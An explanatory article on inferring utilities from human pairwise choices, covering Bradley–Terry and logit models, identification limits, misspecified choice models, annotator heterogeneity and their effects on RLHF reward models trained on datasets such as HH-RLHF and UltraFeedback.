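# Inferring utilities from human choices: adaptive questions, fixed datasets and errors in the choice model

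## What does it mean to infer a utility from choices?

Inferring a utility from choices means estimating how much people value different options by looking at which ones they picked. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers have done this for decades. According to *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides, the economist Daniel McFadden used such methods to predict demand for Bay Area Rapid Transit, the rail network around San Francisco, before it was built. Developers of AI assistants now do something similar on a large scale. They show people two answers to a request, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to build a scoring rule for training the assistant.

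A researcher can't observe a person's utilities directly, so inferring them from the person's choices requires an assumption about how utilities produce choices. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred utilities can be wrong too. The size of the error may depend on which questions the researcher asked, and on whether the researcher fixed them in advance or chose each one based on earlier answers.

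### Utilities and choice models

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get limescale out of a kettle and sees two answers. Answer A is a short recipe with vinegar, and answer B is longer and explains the chemistry first. The person clicks on A.

A utility is a number that represents how much a person values an option. Researchers call these numbers rewards when they use them to train an AI system. If a person clicks on option A instead of B, the click suggests that A has the higher utility, but not by how much, and the same person might have clicked on B on a less hurried day. Because choices can vary like this, researchers assume a choice model, which is a rule that turns the utilities of the available options into a probability of choosing each one.

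For pairs, the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Write u(A) and u(B) for the two utilities. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[u(A) − u(B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the utility gap, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the person chooses A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised the formula in the late 1920s to rank chess players, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) lists later uses, from educational assessment to language models.

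The extension to longer menus is the multinomial logit model, also known as Luce's choice model. Each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(A from the menu) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C))]

If we add an answer C, a single unhelpful line with utility 0, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the person picks A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. A is still 2.7 times as likely as B, and this ratio stays the same whatever other answers are on the menu. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics have long considered this property too restrictive.

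The random utility model is a common explanation for the randomness in choices. It adds a random disturbance to each option's utility at the moment of choice, and the person takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model for pairs and the multinomial logit for menus. Gaussian disturbances give the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a slightly different S-curve.

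When many people label answers for an AI company, the account needs reinterpreting. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one interpretation in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a single true utility, every annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the two biased values determine the annotator's choice. Under this interpretation, the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. The same formula can therefore describe one person who wavers or many people who are each certain but disagree, and we can't tell which from a dataset with one choice per question.

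### From choices back to utilities

Suppose the person faces the two kettle answers ten times and picks A seven times. Maximum likelihood fitting selects the utilities under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A, the logarithm of the likelihood is

7 log p + 3 log(1 − p)

which peaks at p = 0.7. The matching utility gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With thousands of options there is no such shortcut, but the principle carries over: add up the log-probabilities of all the recorded choices, and adjust the utilities until the sum is as large as possible. Indirect evidence counts as well. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the fit places A above C even when nobody has compared them.

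If an option wins every comparison, the method has no finite estimate of its utility, because a higher value always fits the choices slightly better. Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition for a finite estimate, which Ford proved in 1957. However the options are split into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten an option in the other.

Bayesian updating avoids the problem by starting from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible utilities before any choices are observed. Each choice then raises the probability of the utilities that made it more likely and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose A's utility minus B's is either +1 or −1, with equal probability at the start. A click on A has probability 0.73 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so it raises the probability of +1 from 50% to 73%. A second click on A raises it to 88%, and a click on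 B after that returns it to 73%. The updated distribution is called the posterior, and its spread shows how much uncertainty remains. Many methods for choosing the next question use this spread.

### What choices cannot reveal

Even with a correct choice model and unlimited answers, choices cannot reveal the absolute level of a person's utilities. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the gap between two utilities, so utilities of 2 and 1 predict the same behaviour as utilities of 102 and 101. Choices therefore cannot show whether the person found both kettle answers excellent or both useless. Statisticians set the zero point by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero.

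This matters for AI assistants because a comparison normally pairs two answers to the same request, which leaves a separate constant undetermined for each request. Clicks on answers about kettles and on answers about tax returns therefore do not show which request the assistant handled better.

The scale of utility also can't be inferred from choices, because it can't be separated from the amount of noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common variant of the formula that multiplies the utility gap by a parameter β, often called rationality. The larger β is, the more closely choices follow utilities. But a gap of 1 with β = 2 gives the same 88% chance of choosing the higher-utility option as a gap of 2 with β = 1, so choices determine only the product. Analysts usually set β to 1, which makes differences in β show up as differences in the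 estimated utilities. Someone who cares a lot but clicks carelessly can then look the same as someone who cares little but clicks carefully. It is therefore risky to read a large estimated gap as strong feeling, or to compare the sizes of different people's gaps.

### A wrong model and too little data

More data of the right kind can fix both a shortage of choices and missing comparisons between options. If the true utility gap between two options is 1, an estimate of it has a standard error of about 0.7 from ten choices and about 0.07 from a thousand. If nobody has compared any answer in one group with any answer in another, the offset between the groups is unknown, but we can estimate it by asking further questions that compare answers across the groups.

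A choice model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true choice probabilities. Suppose that over a very long run a person picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gap is then 1 at each step and 2 between A and C, so the person should pick A over C 88% of the time. If they pick A over C only 60% of the time, no three utilities can match all three figures.

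Fang and colleagues explain why the Bradley–Terry model can fail to match the probabilities of people's choices. A set of n options has n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only n−1 free parameters. With three options, it has two parameters to fit three probabilities, and with a hundred options, it has 99 to fit 4,950. If preferences run in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, no set of utilities can match even the direction of every preference.

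Either part of the model can be wrong. The choice rule may misdescribe how people choose, or the class of utilities may be too narrow even if the rule is right. For example, a model that scores answers by length alone will fail if people also care whether the vinegar recipe works.

The two problems are hard to tell apart in small datasets. If A's true rate of winning against C were 88%, A would still win three or fewer of five trials about one time in nine, so three wins in five would be unremarkable. But 600 wins in 1,000 would rule out that rate. More data of the same kind would make the misfit clearer without removing it.

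### Where the questions come from

So far this section has taken the questions as given. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use the term "comparison distribution" for how often each pair appears in the data, regardless of what the person chose. It is natural to compare this with the target distribution, which is how often each pair will matter when someone uses the inferred utility. For an assistant whose users mostly ask about household jobs, the target distribution consists mostly of pairs of answers about household jobs.

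One way to collect choices is to draw the questions at random from the target distribution. The distribution of questions asked then matches the target, apart from sampling error. This requires knowing the target beforehand, and it can mean asking many questions whose answers are easy to predict.

A static preference dataset is a set of recorded choices whose questions were fixed without regard to the answers. Its makers either chose which pairs to include or used whatever pairs were available. Active elicitation means choosing each question based on the answers so far. Stanford's *Glossary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning from preferences, contrasts this with "passively receiving data". After a few clicks in the kettle example, an active method might drop the pair A and C because the answer is too predictable, and ask about A and B again.

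In a static dataset, the questions don't depend on earlier answers, but the dataset can still be skewed. If nine out of ten requests in a fixed file concern computer code, the file is a poor sample of what people want when they ask about other things, such as kettles. Comparisons between active and static collection can therefore easily confuse the effect of adapting to answers with the effect of an unrepresentative mix of requests.

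The mix of pairs in the data is fairly harmless if the choice model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model can represent the true preferences and the fitted class contains them, likelihood fitting with unlimited data recovers the true choice probabilities for essentially every pair that occurs in the data. A lopsided mix makes the estimates for rare pairs less precise. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the mix can change what the fit converges to.

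### Two static datasets and the reward models trained on them

HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, shows how a mix of questions arises in practice. Its name is short for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the training method it was made for. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to chat with language models about any text-based task they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful one. In a separate part of the project, workers tried to provoke the models into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

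Bai and colleagues' "static" data came in two batches. The first has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons between replies from an early assistant. The second has 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmfulness comparisons between replies that a scoring model had picked as the best of several, most often sixteen. The researchers did not sample these pairs from a defined target population. Workers chose their own topics, and when the researchers checked, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers also left out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so close calls are probably rarer in the dataset than among all the comparisons workers made.

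HH-RLHF does not perfectly fit the definition of a static dataset, because earlier answers had some influence on later questions. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker had chosen, and the scoring model used for the second batch was trained on choices from the first. But nobody selected individual pairs for what they would reveal about utilities, and the questions are fixed for anyone who downloads the file.

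*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) has a more deliberate design. It contains 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, with 20,000 from one collection of user chats, 10,000 from each of two others, and the rest from sources that included tests of truthfulness. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on four qualities, which produced 340,025 pairs of answers. Cui and colleagues aimed for diversity rather than a match with what the users of a particular assistant ask. Because the judgments are GPT-4's, a utility fitted to them describes people only to the extent that GPT-4 judges as people do.

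Developers use files like these to train a reward model, a neural network that scores an assistant's outputs. As Liu and colleagues outline it, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. For each recorded comparison, the network scores both answers, and the training loss is minus the log of the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice. If the network scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other. This is maximum likelihood fitting again, but it fits the network's weights instead of a list of utilities.

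Reward modelling uses a network because a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, too few to estimate a separate utility for it. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. The network has to apply what it learns from one answer to others with similar features, and its scores for unfamiliar answers depend on which answers the dataset contains.

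The fit to recorded choices is usually moderate. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the answer people preferred in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four datasets of human choices, compared with 50% for guessing. We can't tell from that figure whether people's choices were noisy or the choice model was wrong. Bai and colleagues ran a more informative check, comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The two matched very well for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data. However, they claimed this match only for data like the training set, and a good match on average can hide errors that cancel between different kinds of pairs.

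Reward models are rarely used only on data like their training set. Developers next train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues point out that this changes which answers the assistant produces, and some of the new ones may have been rare or absent in the original comparisons. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) use "coverage" to mean how well the collected data span the answers a trained system might give. Comparisons that covered the assistant's answers well when they were collected can therefore cover them badly once training is under way.

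## In what ways do choice models get people wrong?

Errors in a choice model are rarely obvious, because the fitted model still gives every option a utility, even when those utilities are wrong. Some errors make strong preferences look weak. Others make an option's utility too low because it has close substitutes. In the worst case, a learner concludes that a person wants what that person was trying to avoid.

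### Noise of the wrong shape

In the Bradley–Terry model, people very rarely pick the worse option when the utility gap is large. But people misclick, mix up left and right, or answer without reading, and the size of the gap may have little effect on how often they do so. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) models these errors by giving each annotator their own probability of reversing the true preference.

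Someone who reverses 5% of their choices by mistake will never pick the better option more than 95% of the time, however much better it is. A Bradley–Terry model can fit these mistakes only by moving the utilities closer together. A true gap of 5 is estimated as about 2.8, and a true gap of 1 as about 0.9. Because the mistakes shrink large gaps much more than small ones, rescaling the utilities cannot correct the error.

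Choice models can also get people wrong when two options are nearly equal. In these models, even a tiny difference in utility shifts the odds slightly, but a person who can't tell two answers apart may choose at random, so the difference doesn't show in their choices. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training language models with ties as a third possible response, notes that the two answers in a preference pair often barely differ. A model with only two outcomes must either discard such a tie or learn a false preference from it.

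Forcing people to choose makes the fitted gap between two utilities too small, while throwing out ties makes it too large. Suppose 45% of people prefer answer A, 15% prefer answer B and 40% have no preference. If everyone must choose and the undecided flip coins, A wins 65% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.62. If the researcher throws out the ties, A wins 75% of the time and the gap is 1.10. Bai and colleagues left the weakest preferences out of HH-RLHF, which probably also widened the gaps fitted to that dataset.

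Consistency also varies between people and between questions, but the usual fit assumes a single value of the rationality parameter β. If annotators are half as consistent on tax questions as on kettle questions, the fit will estimate the utility gaps between tax answers at half their true size relative to the gaps between kettle answers. An assistant trained on these estimates would give too little weight to the quality of its tax advice.

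*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) replaces the single β with a separate β for each annotation. A language model estimates how likely a cognitive bias is to have influenced the choice, and the method sets β accordingly. This improved reward learning even when the bias detection was imperfect. The language model's estimate matters because choices alone determine only the product of β and the utility gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not interpret its fitted scale as annotator noise, since annotators can also disagree because the task is unclear or because they want different things.

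### Menus and near-duplicates

The multinomial logit model assumes that the ratio between two options' probabilities stays the same whatever other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the standard counterexample to it involves buses.

A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that leaves at the same moment and offers the same service. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the shares become 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. A logit fit to these shares puts the car's utility above each bus's by

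ln(0.50 / 0.25) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

But if the commuter can choose only between the car and the red bus, they pick each half the time, which implies a gap of zero. The same is true for the car and the blue bus, and for the two buses. The three-way data imply a gap of 0.69 between the car and either bus, even though the commuter's feelings about cars and buses do not change.

The mistake becomes visible when the available options change. In *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013), the blue bus goes out of service and the fitted model predicts that the commuter will now drive two-thirds of the time, when the right answer is half. In *Nested logit models*, Bierlaire adds an option instead. He starts with a car and a bus of equal utility, then splits the bus into two that differ only in colour. The model gives each of the three options a one-third share, so the car loses a third of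 its passengers.

Utilities learned from menus that contain near-duplicates are too low for the duplicated option, while utilities learned from pairs exaggerate the duplicates' combined share of a longer menu. If a dataset contains equal numbers of three-way choices and car-against-bus choices, the fitted utility gap between car and bus is about 0.35, a compromise that gives the wrong probabilities for both kinds of question.

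*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) notes that similar options and decoys also change the ratios of people's choices. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. Suppose someone adds a garbled copy of the vinegar recipe to the kettle menu. Hardly anyone picks the copy, but it can make the original look good by comparison and raise its share. A logit fit then overvalues the original, though it would have undervalued it if the copy had been good.

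Near-duplicates are common in text because the same thing can be said in many ways. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of the one-word messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but the choice models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback imply that it does.

### Treating many people as one

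Most reward models assign one utility to each answer, regardless of who is judging. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, a single utility can be consistent with disagreement between people if their personal biases follow the right distribution. Often the biases won't follow it, for example when annotators fall into two camps.

Suppose half of the annotators have a utility gap of +3 in favour of answer A and the other half have a gap of −1, so the mean gap is 1. The first group picks A 95% of the time and the second group 27% of the time, so A wins about 61% of choices overall. The single gap that would produce 61% is ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45, less than half of the mean.

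The shortfall arises because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. If the first group's gap doubled to 6, the mean gap would rise from 1 to 2.5. But this group already picks A nearly every time, so its choices would hardly change, and the fitted gap would rise only to about 0.55.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, study utilities that are weighted sums of features. They show that when the feature differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution, the standard fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so someone who almost always knows which answer they want gets almost no weight.

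This can reverse the estimated preference. In a version of Aouad and colleagues' two-group example, 70% of people favour an option by 1 and 30% oppose it by 4. The average utility is −0.5, but people choose the option 52% of the time, so its fitted utility is slightly positive. In their simulations with artificial personas calibrated to real people, the standard fit disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of comparisons.

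Whether this is an error depends on how the utilities will be used. Averaging them across people is meaningful only if people's units are comparable, which choices can't establish. Someone who doesn't want intense preferences to count for more might not mind the discount.

But the standard fit settles disagreements between annotators by a rule that few developers chose deliberately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and a free utility for each answer, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. This ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

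Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, illustrate this with summaries of different lengths and three equally large groups:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others in about 50.3% of choices, so the fit puts it first. A small change in the numbers would remove that margin. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew survey of 5,101 people about buying electric cars. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and the answer with the highest Borda score was no group's favourite. Those utilities also came from an assumed choice rule, so the result shows that the effect can arise with realistic numbers, but not how often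 it does.

The Borda score also brings the near-duplicate problem back into pairwise data. A language model may produce ten paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another. Every other answer is then compared mostly with the paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of paraphrases reflects how the candidates were sampled and filtered as much as what people prefer.

### Why pairs can't reveal the mix of people

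If each person makes only one anonymous pairwise choice, a researcher cannot in general solve this by fitting several groups instead of one, even with data from infinitely many people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this with a short example in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. In it, half of the population has some set of tastes and the other half has exactly the opposite. If the first half prefers A to B with probability p, the second half does so with probability 1 − p, and the average is 50%. This holds for every pair, so the dataset looks the same as one from people who have no preferences.

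A choice among three options can tell the two populations apart. Suppose half of the people gain 3 units of utility at each step from a short answer to a medium one to a long one, and the other half lose 3 units at each step. The multinomial logit model then gives these shares:

| | Nobody has a preference | Half want long, half want short |
|---|---|---|
| Medium chosen over long | 50% | 50% |
| Medium chosen over short | 50% | 50% |
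| Long chosen over short | 50% | 50% |
| Medium chosen from all three | 33% | 5% |

A person who picks the medium answer from three prefers it to both the short and the long one. Pairwise comparisons collected from different people don't show whether the people who prefer medium to long are the same ones who prefer medium to short. In the divided population they are mostly different people, which shows up as a low share for medium when all three answers are offered.

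Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem from econometrics: with unlimited people, each person's top choice from one menu of at least three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, without a full ranking. The theorem assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features, that these features vary freely in every direction around zero, that people's tastes are unrelated to which options they see, and that the distribution of tastes doesn't have very heavy tails.

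They then tested this on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice, and an algorithm sorted the people into types and trained a language model for each type. For each of the two opposed personalities, the best model predicted about 58% of preferences when it was trained on choices from three options, compared with about 52% and 55% when it was trained on choices from pairs. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three options (63%) than with pairs (65%). Models trained with the true types known reached 71–77%. The theoretical advantage of three options was therefore visible in this experiment, but small.

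However, the theorem assumes that each individual follows the multinomial logit model, which fails in the red and blue bus example. If two of the three answers are near-duplicates, their low individual shares could be mistaken for evidence of a divided population. Longer menus solve one identification problem but make the results depend more on how people respond to menus.

Another option is to ask each person about enough pairs to estimate their individual tastes. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features, which Chidambaram and colleagues consider impractical for realistic reward models. A more modest approach is to ask the same people some of the questions twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, note that a 50/50 result could come from people who each waver, from two firmly opposed camps, or from people with no preference whom the interface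 forces to choose. In all three cases, two different people disagree half the time. But when asked again, members of firm camps repeat their earlier answers, while the others change theirs half the time. Adding an "I can't say" button then separates people who waver from those with no preference.

### Missing features and interactions

Even when everyone agrees and the noise has the right form, the model may leave out a feature that people care about. It then attributes the effect of the missing feature to the features it includes.

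Suppose a model's only input is answer length, but people value a longer answer 1 unit more than a shorter one and a correct answer 2 units more than an incorrect one. If every pair contains one correct answer, the longer answer's total advantage is +3 when it is correct and −1 when it isn't, the same two gaps as in the example with two camps of annotators. If the longer answer is correct in half of the pairs, the fitted value of length is again about 0.45 instead of 1, even though everyone has the same preferences.

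The distortion can also go the other way. If the longer answer is correct in 80% of the pairs, the model estimates the value of length at about 1.5, because it attributes the value of correctness to length. If the longer answer is correct in only 20% of them, the estimate is about −0.4, and length looks like a drawback. The direction of the error depends on how the missing feature correlates with the included one in the dataset.

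Interactions between features cause similar trouble. A person may want a long answer about a tax return and a short one about a kettle. A model with a single weight for length might estimate a mild preference for long answers in both cases, which would be wrong for the kettle. Neural reward models are far more flexible, but they too learn within a limited class of functions, and Halpern and colleagues treat restrictions on that class as a separate source of failures.

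### Options the person never had

A choice is informative only in relation to its alternatives, so the learner needs to know what they were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

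Transport researchers have long dealt with the problem of not knowing which options a traveller chose from. *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Application to Short-Term Travel Decisions* distinguishes the options that exist from those available to a traveller, and adds that the traveller may not be aware of them all. One response is to estimate the probability that the traveller chose from each possible set of options, instead of assuming one set.

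Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm from wrong assumptions about which options a person had. A simulated person chose the best available path across a small grid with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated robot saw the path, assumed which other paths the person could have taken, and inferred how much the person cared about lava and about time. The researchers then calculated the robot's regret, which is how much reward it lost by planning with this belief instead of the one it would have formed with the right set of options.

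The median regret was zero in every category, so assuming the wrong set of options often did no harm, but the mean varied widely. When the best path was open to the person and the robot's set only partly overlapped with the person's real options, the mean regret was −0.001. When the best path was not open to the person, the mean was 0.228 if the robot's set included all of the person's real options and 2.059 if the sets only partly overlapped. The worst single case in that last category reached 24.7.

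In that last category, the robot can infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person dislikes long answers and has to choose between one of 400 words and one of 500. They pick the 400-word answer. If the robot believes the alternatives had 100 and 200 words, it concludes that the person likes long answers, because they seem to have picked the longest one. In the grid simulation, the person took the less bad of two bad paths, and the robot inferred that they liked long paths through lava.

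Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. If the learner's set of options includes everything the person could choose, and the person had at least two options, the set must contain something worse than what they picked, which limits how wrong the inference can be. This doesn't help in the peanut example, because the shopper noticed only the worse of the two packets.

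When people compare two answers on a screen, the options are known, so this error should be less common in preference datasets than in robotics. It can still occur if an annotator reads the first answer and skips the second.

### Risk, time and mistaken beliefs

When actions have uncertain or delayed consequences, choice models usually assume that a person knows the long-run expected value of each action and tends to pick the one with the higher value, with random errors. This assumption is called noisy rationality, or often Boltzmann rationality. But people's errors are often systematic, so averaging over more choices doesn't cancel them.

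A problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953 shows how a sure option can affect the utilities inferred from people's choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If they maximise expected utility, and winning nothing has a utility of zero, $1 million must be worth more than 91% as much to them as $5 million. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, which implies that $1 million is worth less than 91% as much. Choices that include a sure option therefore make the larger prize look less valuable, relative to the smaller one, than choices between two long shots do.

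Impatience also distorts inferred utilities. If someone picks a cleaning method that works in one minute over a slower one that won't scratch the kettle, a choice model in which people weigh the future properly will imply that this person doesn't mind scratches, even though they may mind them a great deal next week.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many such biases in one framework. They used simulated people, because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person and don't know a real person's true rewards. Their starting point was the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a situation s for a perfectly rational planner:

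V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the value of the next situation s′, discounted by γ, and averages over the possible outcomes. It then chooses the action with the highest average. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of irrational planner by changing one part of the equation at a time. Replacing the maximum with a softer version produced random errors. Changing the probabilities produced optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the rewards produced loss aversion. Changing how the planner combined present and future rewards produced several kinds of short-sightedness.

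They ran these planners in 20 small random environments, as well as a grid world and a driving simulation, and used Bayesian updating to infer the rewards from the behaviour. First they gave the learner the correct model of each bias. With enough data, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting at which the planner's behaviour revealed more about its rewards than perfectly rational behaviour did. In the driving simulation, a short-sighted planner overtook only if its rewards strongly favoured speed, while a planner that looked far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever its rewards were, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about them.

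The learner then assumed noisy rationality for everyone. The loss in accuracy from this wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between the biases. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. In one grid example, a short-sighted planner walked to a small nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond its horizon, and the learner treated this as evidence that the larger reward was worth little more than the small one.

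The learner didn't need a perfect model, however. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. When the planner was short-sighted, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better. The tests used small artificial worlds in which the researchers knew exactly which bias was present, whereas real people have several biases at once.

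Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how good a model has to be. They first proved that for tasks with continuous actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. The proof depends on a contrived person who deviates at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they proved a reassuring bound:

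expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones, and c measures how sharply the data distinguish between different rewards. Halving the model error halves the bound. The condition roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a person switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it. In their experiments, which included a lunar landing game with human players, small model errors did not lead to large reward errors. This is consistent with the earlier results, because a short-sighted planner differs greatly from a noisily rational one.

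More recent work questions whether noisy rationality is a sensible approximation to limited human abilities. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action exactly before adding noise. People who are still learning a task can't do that, and their early choices partly reflect what they don't yet know. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) discusses earlier methods that try to infer people's beliefs about consequences along with their rewards.

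Inferring a person's utilities and biases from the same choices is hard, because different combinations of the two can often explain those choices. Someone who avoids a risky cleaning method may hate scratches, or may overestimate how often the method causes them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) therefore examines whether a person's bias can be identified from their behaviour, before anyone tries to correct for it.

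## What does a fixed dataset yield when the choice model is wrong?

When the choice model is wrong, a fixed dataset still yields one set of utilities. With enough answers, these are the utilities whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the true ones, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, with common pairs counting more than rare ones. Two researchers could therefore study the same people with the same model, collect unlimited answers, and still infer different utilities because they asked about the pairs in different proportions. In some cases they would disagree about which option people value most.

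### What the fit minimises

Suppose people pick A over B with true probability p, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts q from the current utilities. The loss for one comparison is −log q if the person picks A and −log(1 − q) if they pick B. Over many answers the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which equals the sum of two parts:

entropy: −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

divergence: p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

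The entropy is the loss that remains even with perfect predictions, because the choices are random. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.5, the loss is 0.693, made up of 0.673 entropy and 0.020 divergence. Changing the utilities does not affect the entropy, so minimising the loss means minimising the divergence.

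A dataset contains many pairs, and the same utilities have to serve all of them. Write w(i,j) for the share of comparisons that involve options i and j. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, up to constants that don't depend on the utilities, the Bradley–Terry loss is

Σ w(i,j) × divergence between p(i,j) and q(i,j)

The shares w(i,j) are the comparison distribution. The utilities that minimise this sum are the best-fitting utilities for that distribution. The result holds whether the researcher estimates a free utility for every option or trains a neural network.

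Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 artificial items. They generated one set of choices from a Bradley–Terry model and another from probabilities that no utilities could reproduce but that had the same best-fitting utilities. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted utilities approached those best-fitting values in both cases. The predicted probabilities ended up off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the model was right and by 6.6 points when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, extra data mostly brought the fitted utilities closer to values that still predicted the probabilities inaccurately.

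### The mix of pairs under a correct model

If the choice model is right, the true utilities make the divergence zero for every pair. The weighted sum is then zero whatever the weights, so the mix of pairs doesn't affect the utilities that the fit converges to.

Suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 69%. These figures fit the Bradley–Terry model, with a utility gap of 0.41 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. With a thousand answers, the estimated A–B gap has a standard error of about 0.09 if 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between B and C and 10% between A and C, and about 0.15 if the shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. With either split, the standard error shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches 0.41 as answers accumulate.

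This requires the comparisons to link all the options. The links can also be weak, and Pukdee and colleagues measure their strength with the connectivity degree. For two candidate utility functions, they divide how much the functions differ on the pairs in the data by how much they differ on the options that matter later. The connectivity degree is the smallest value of this ratio for any two candidates. If it is near zero, two functions can make almost the same predictions for the recorded pairs and still differ on the options that matter later. The bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

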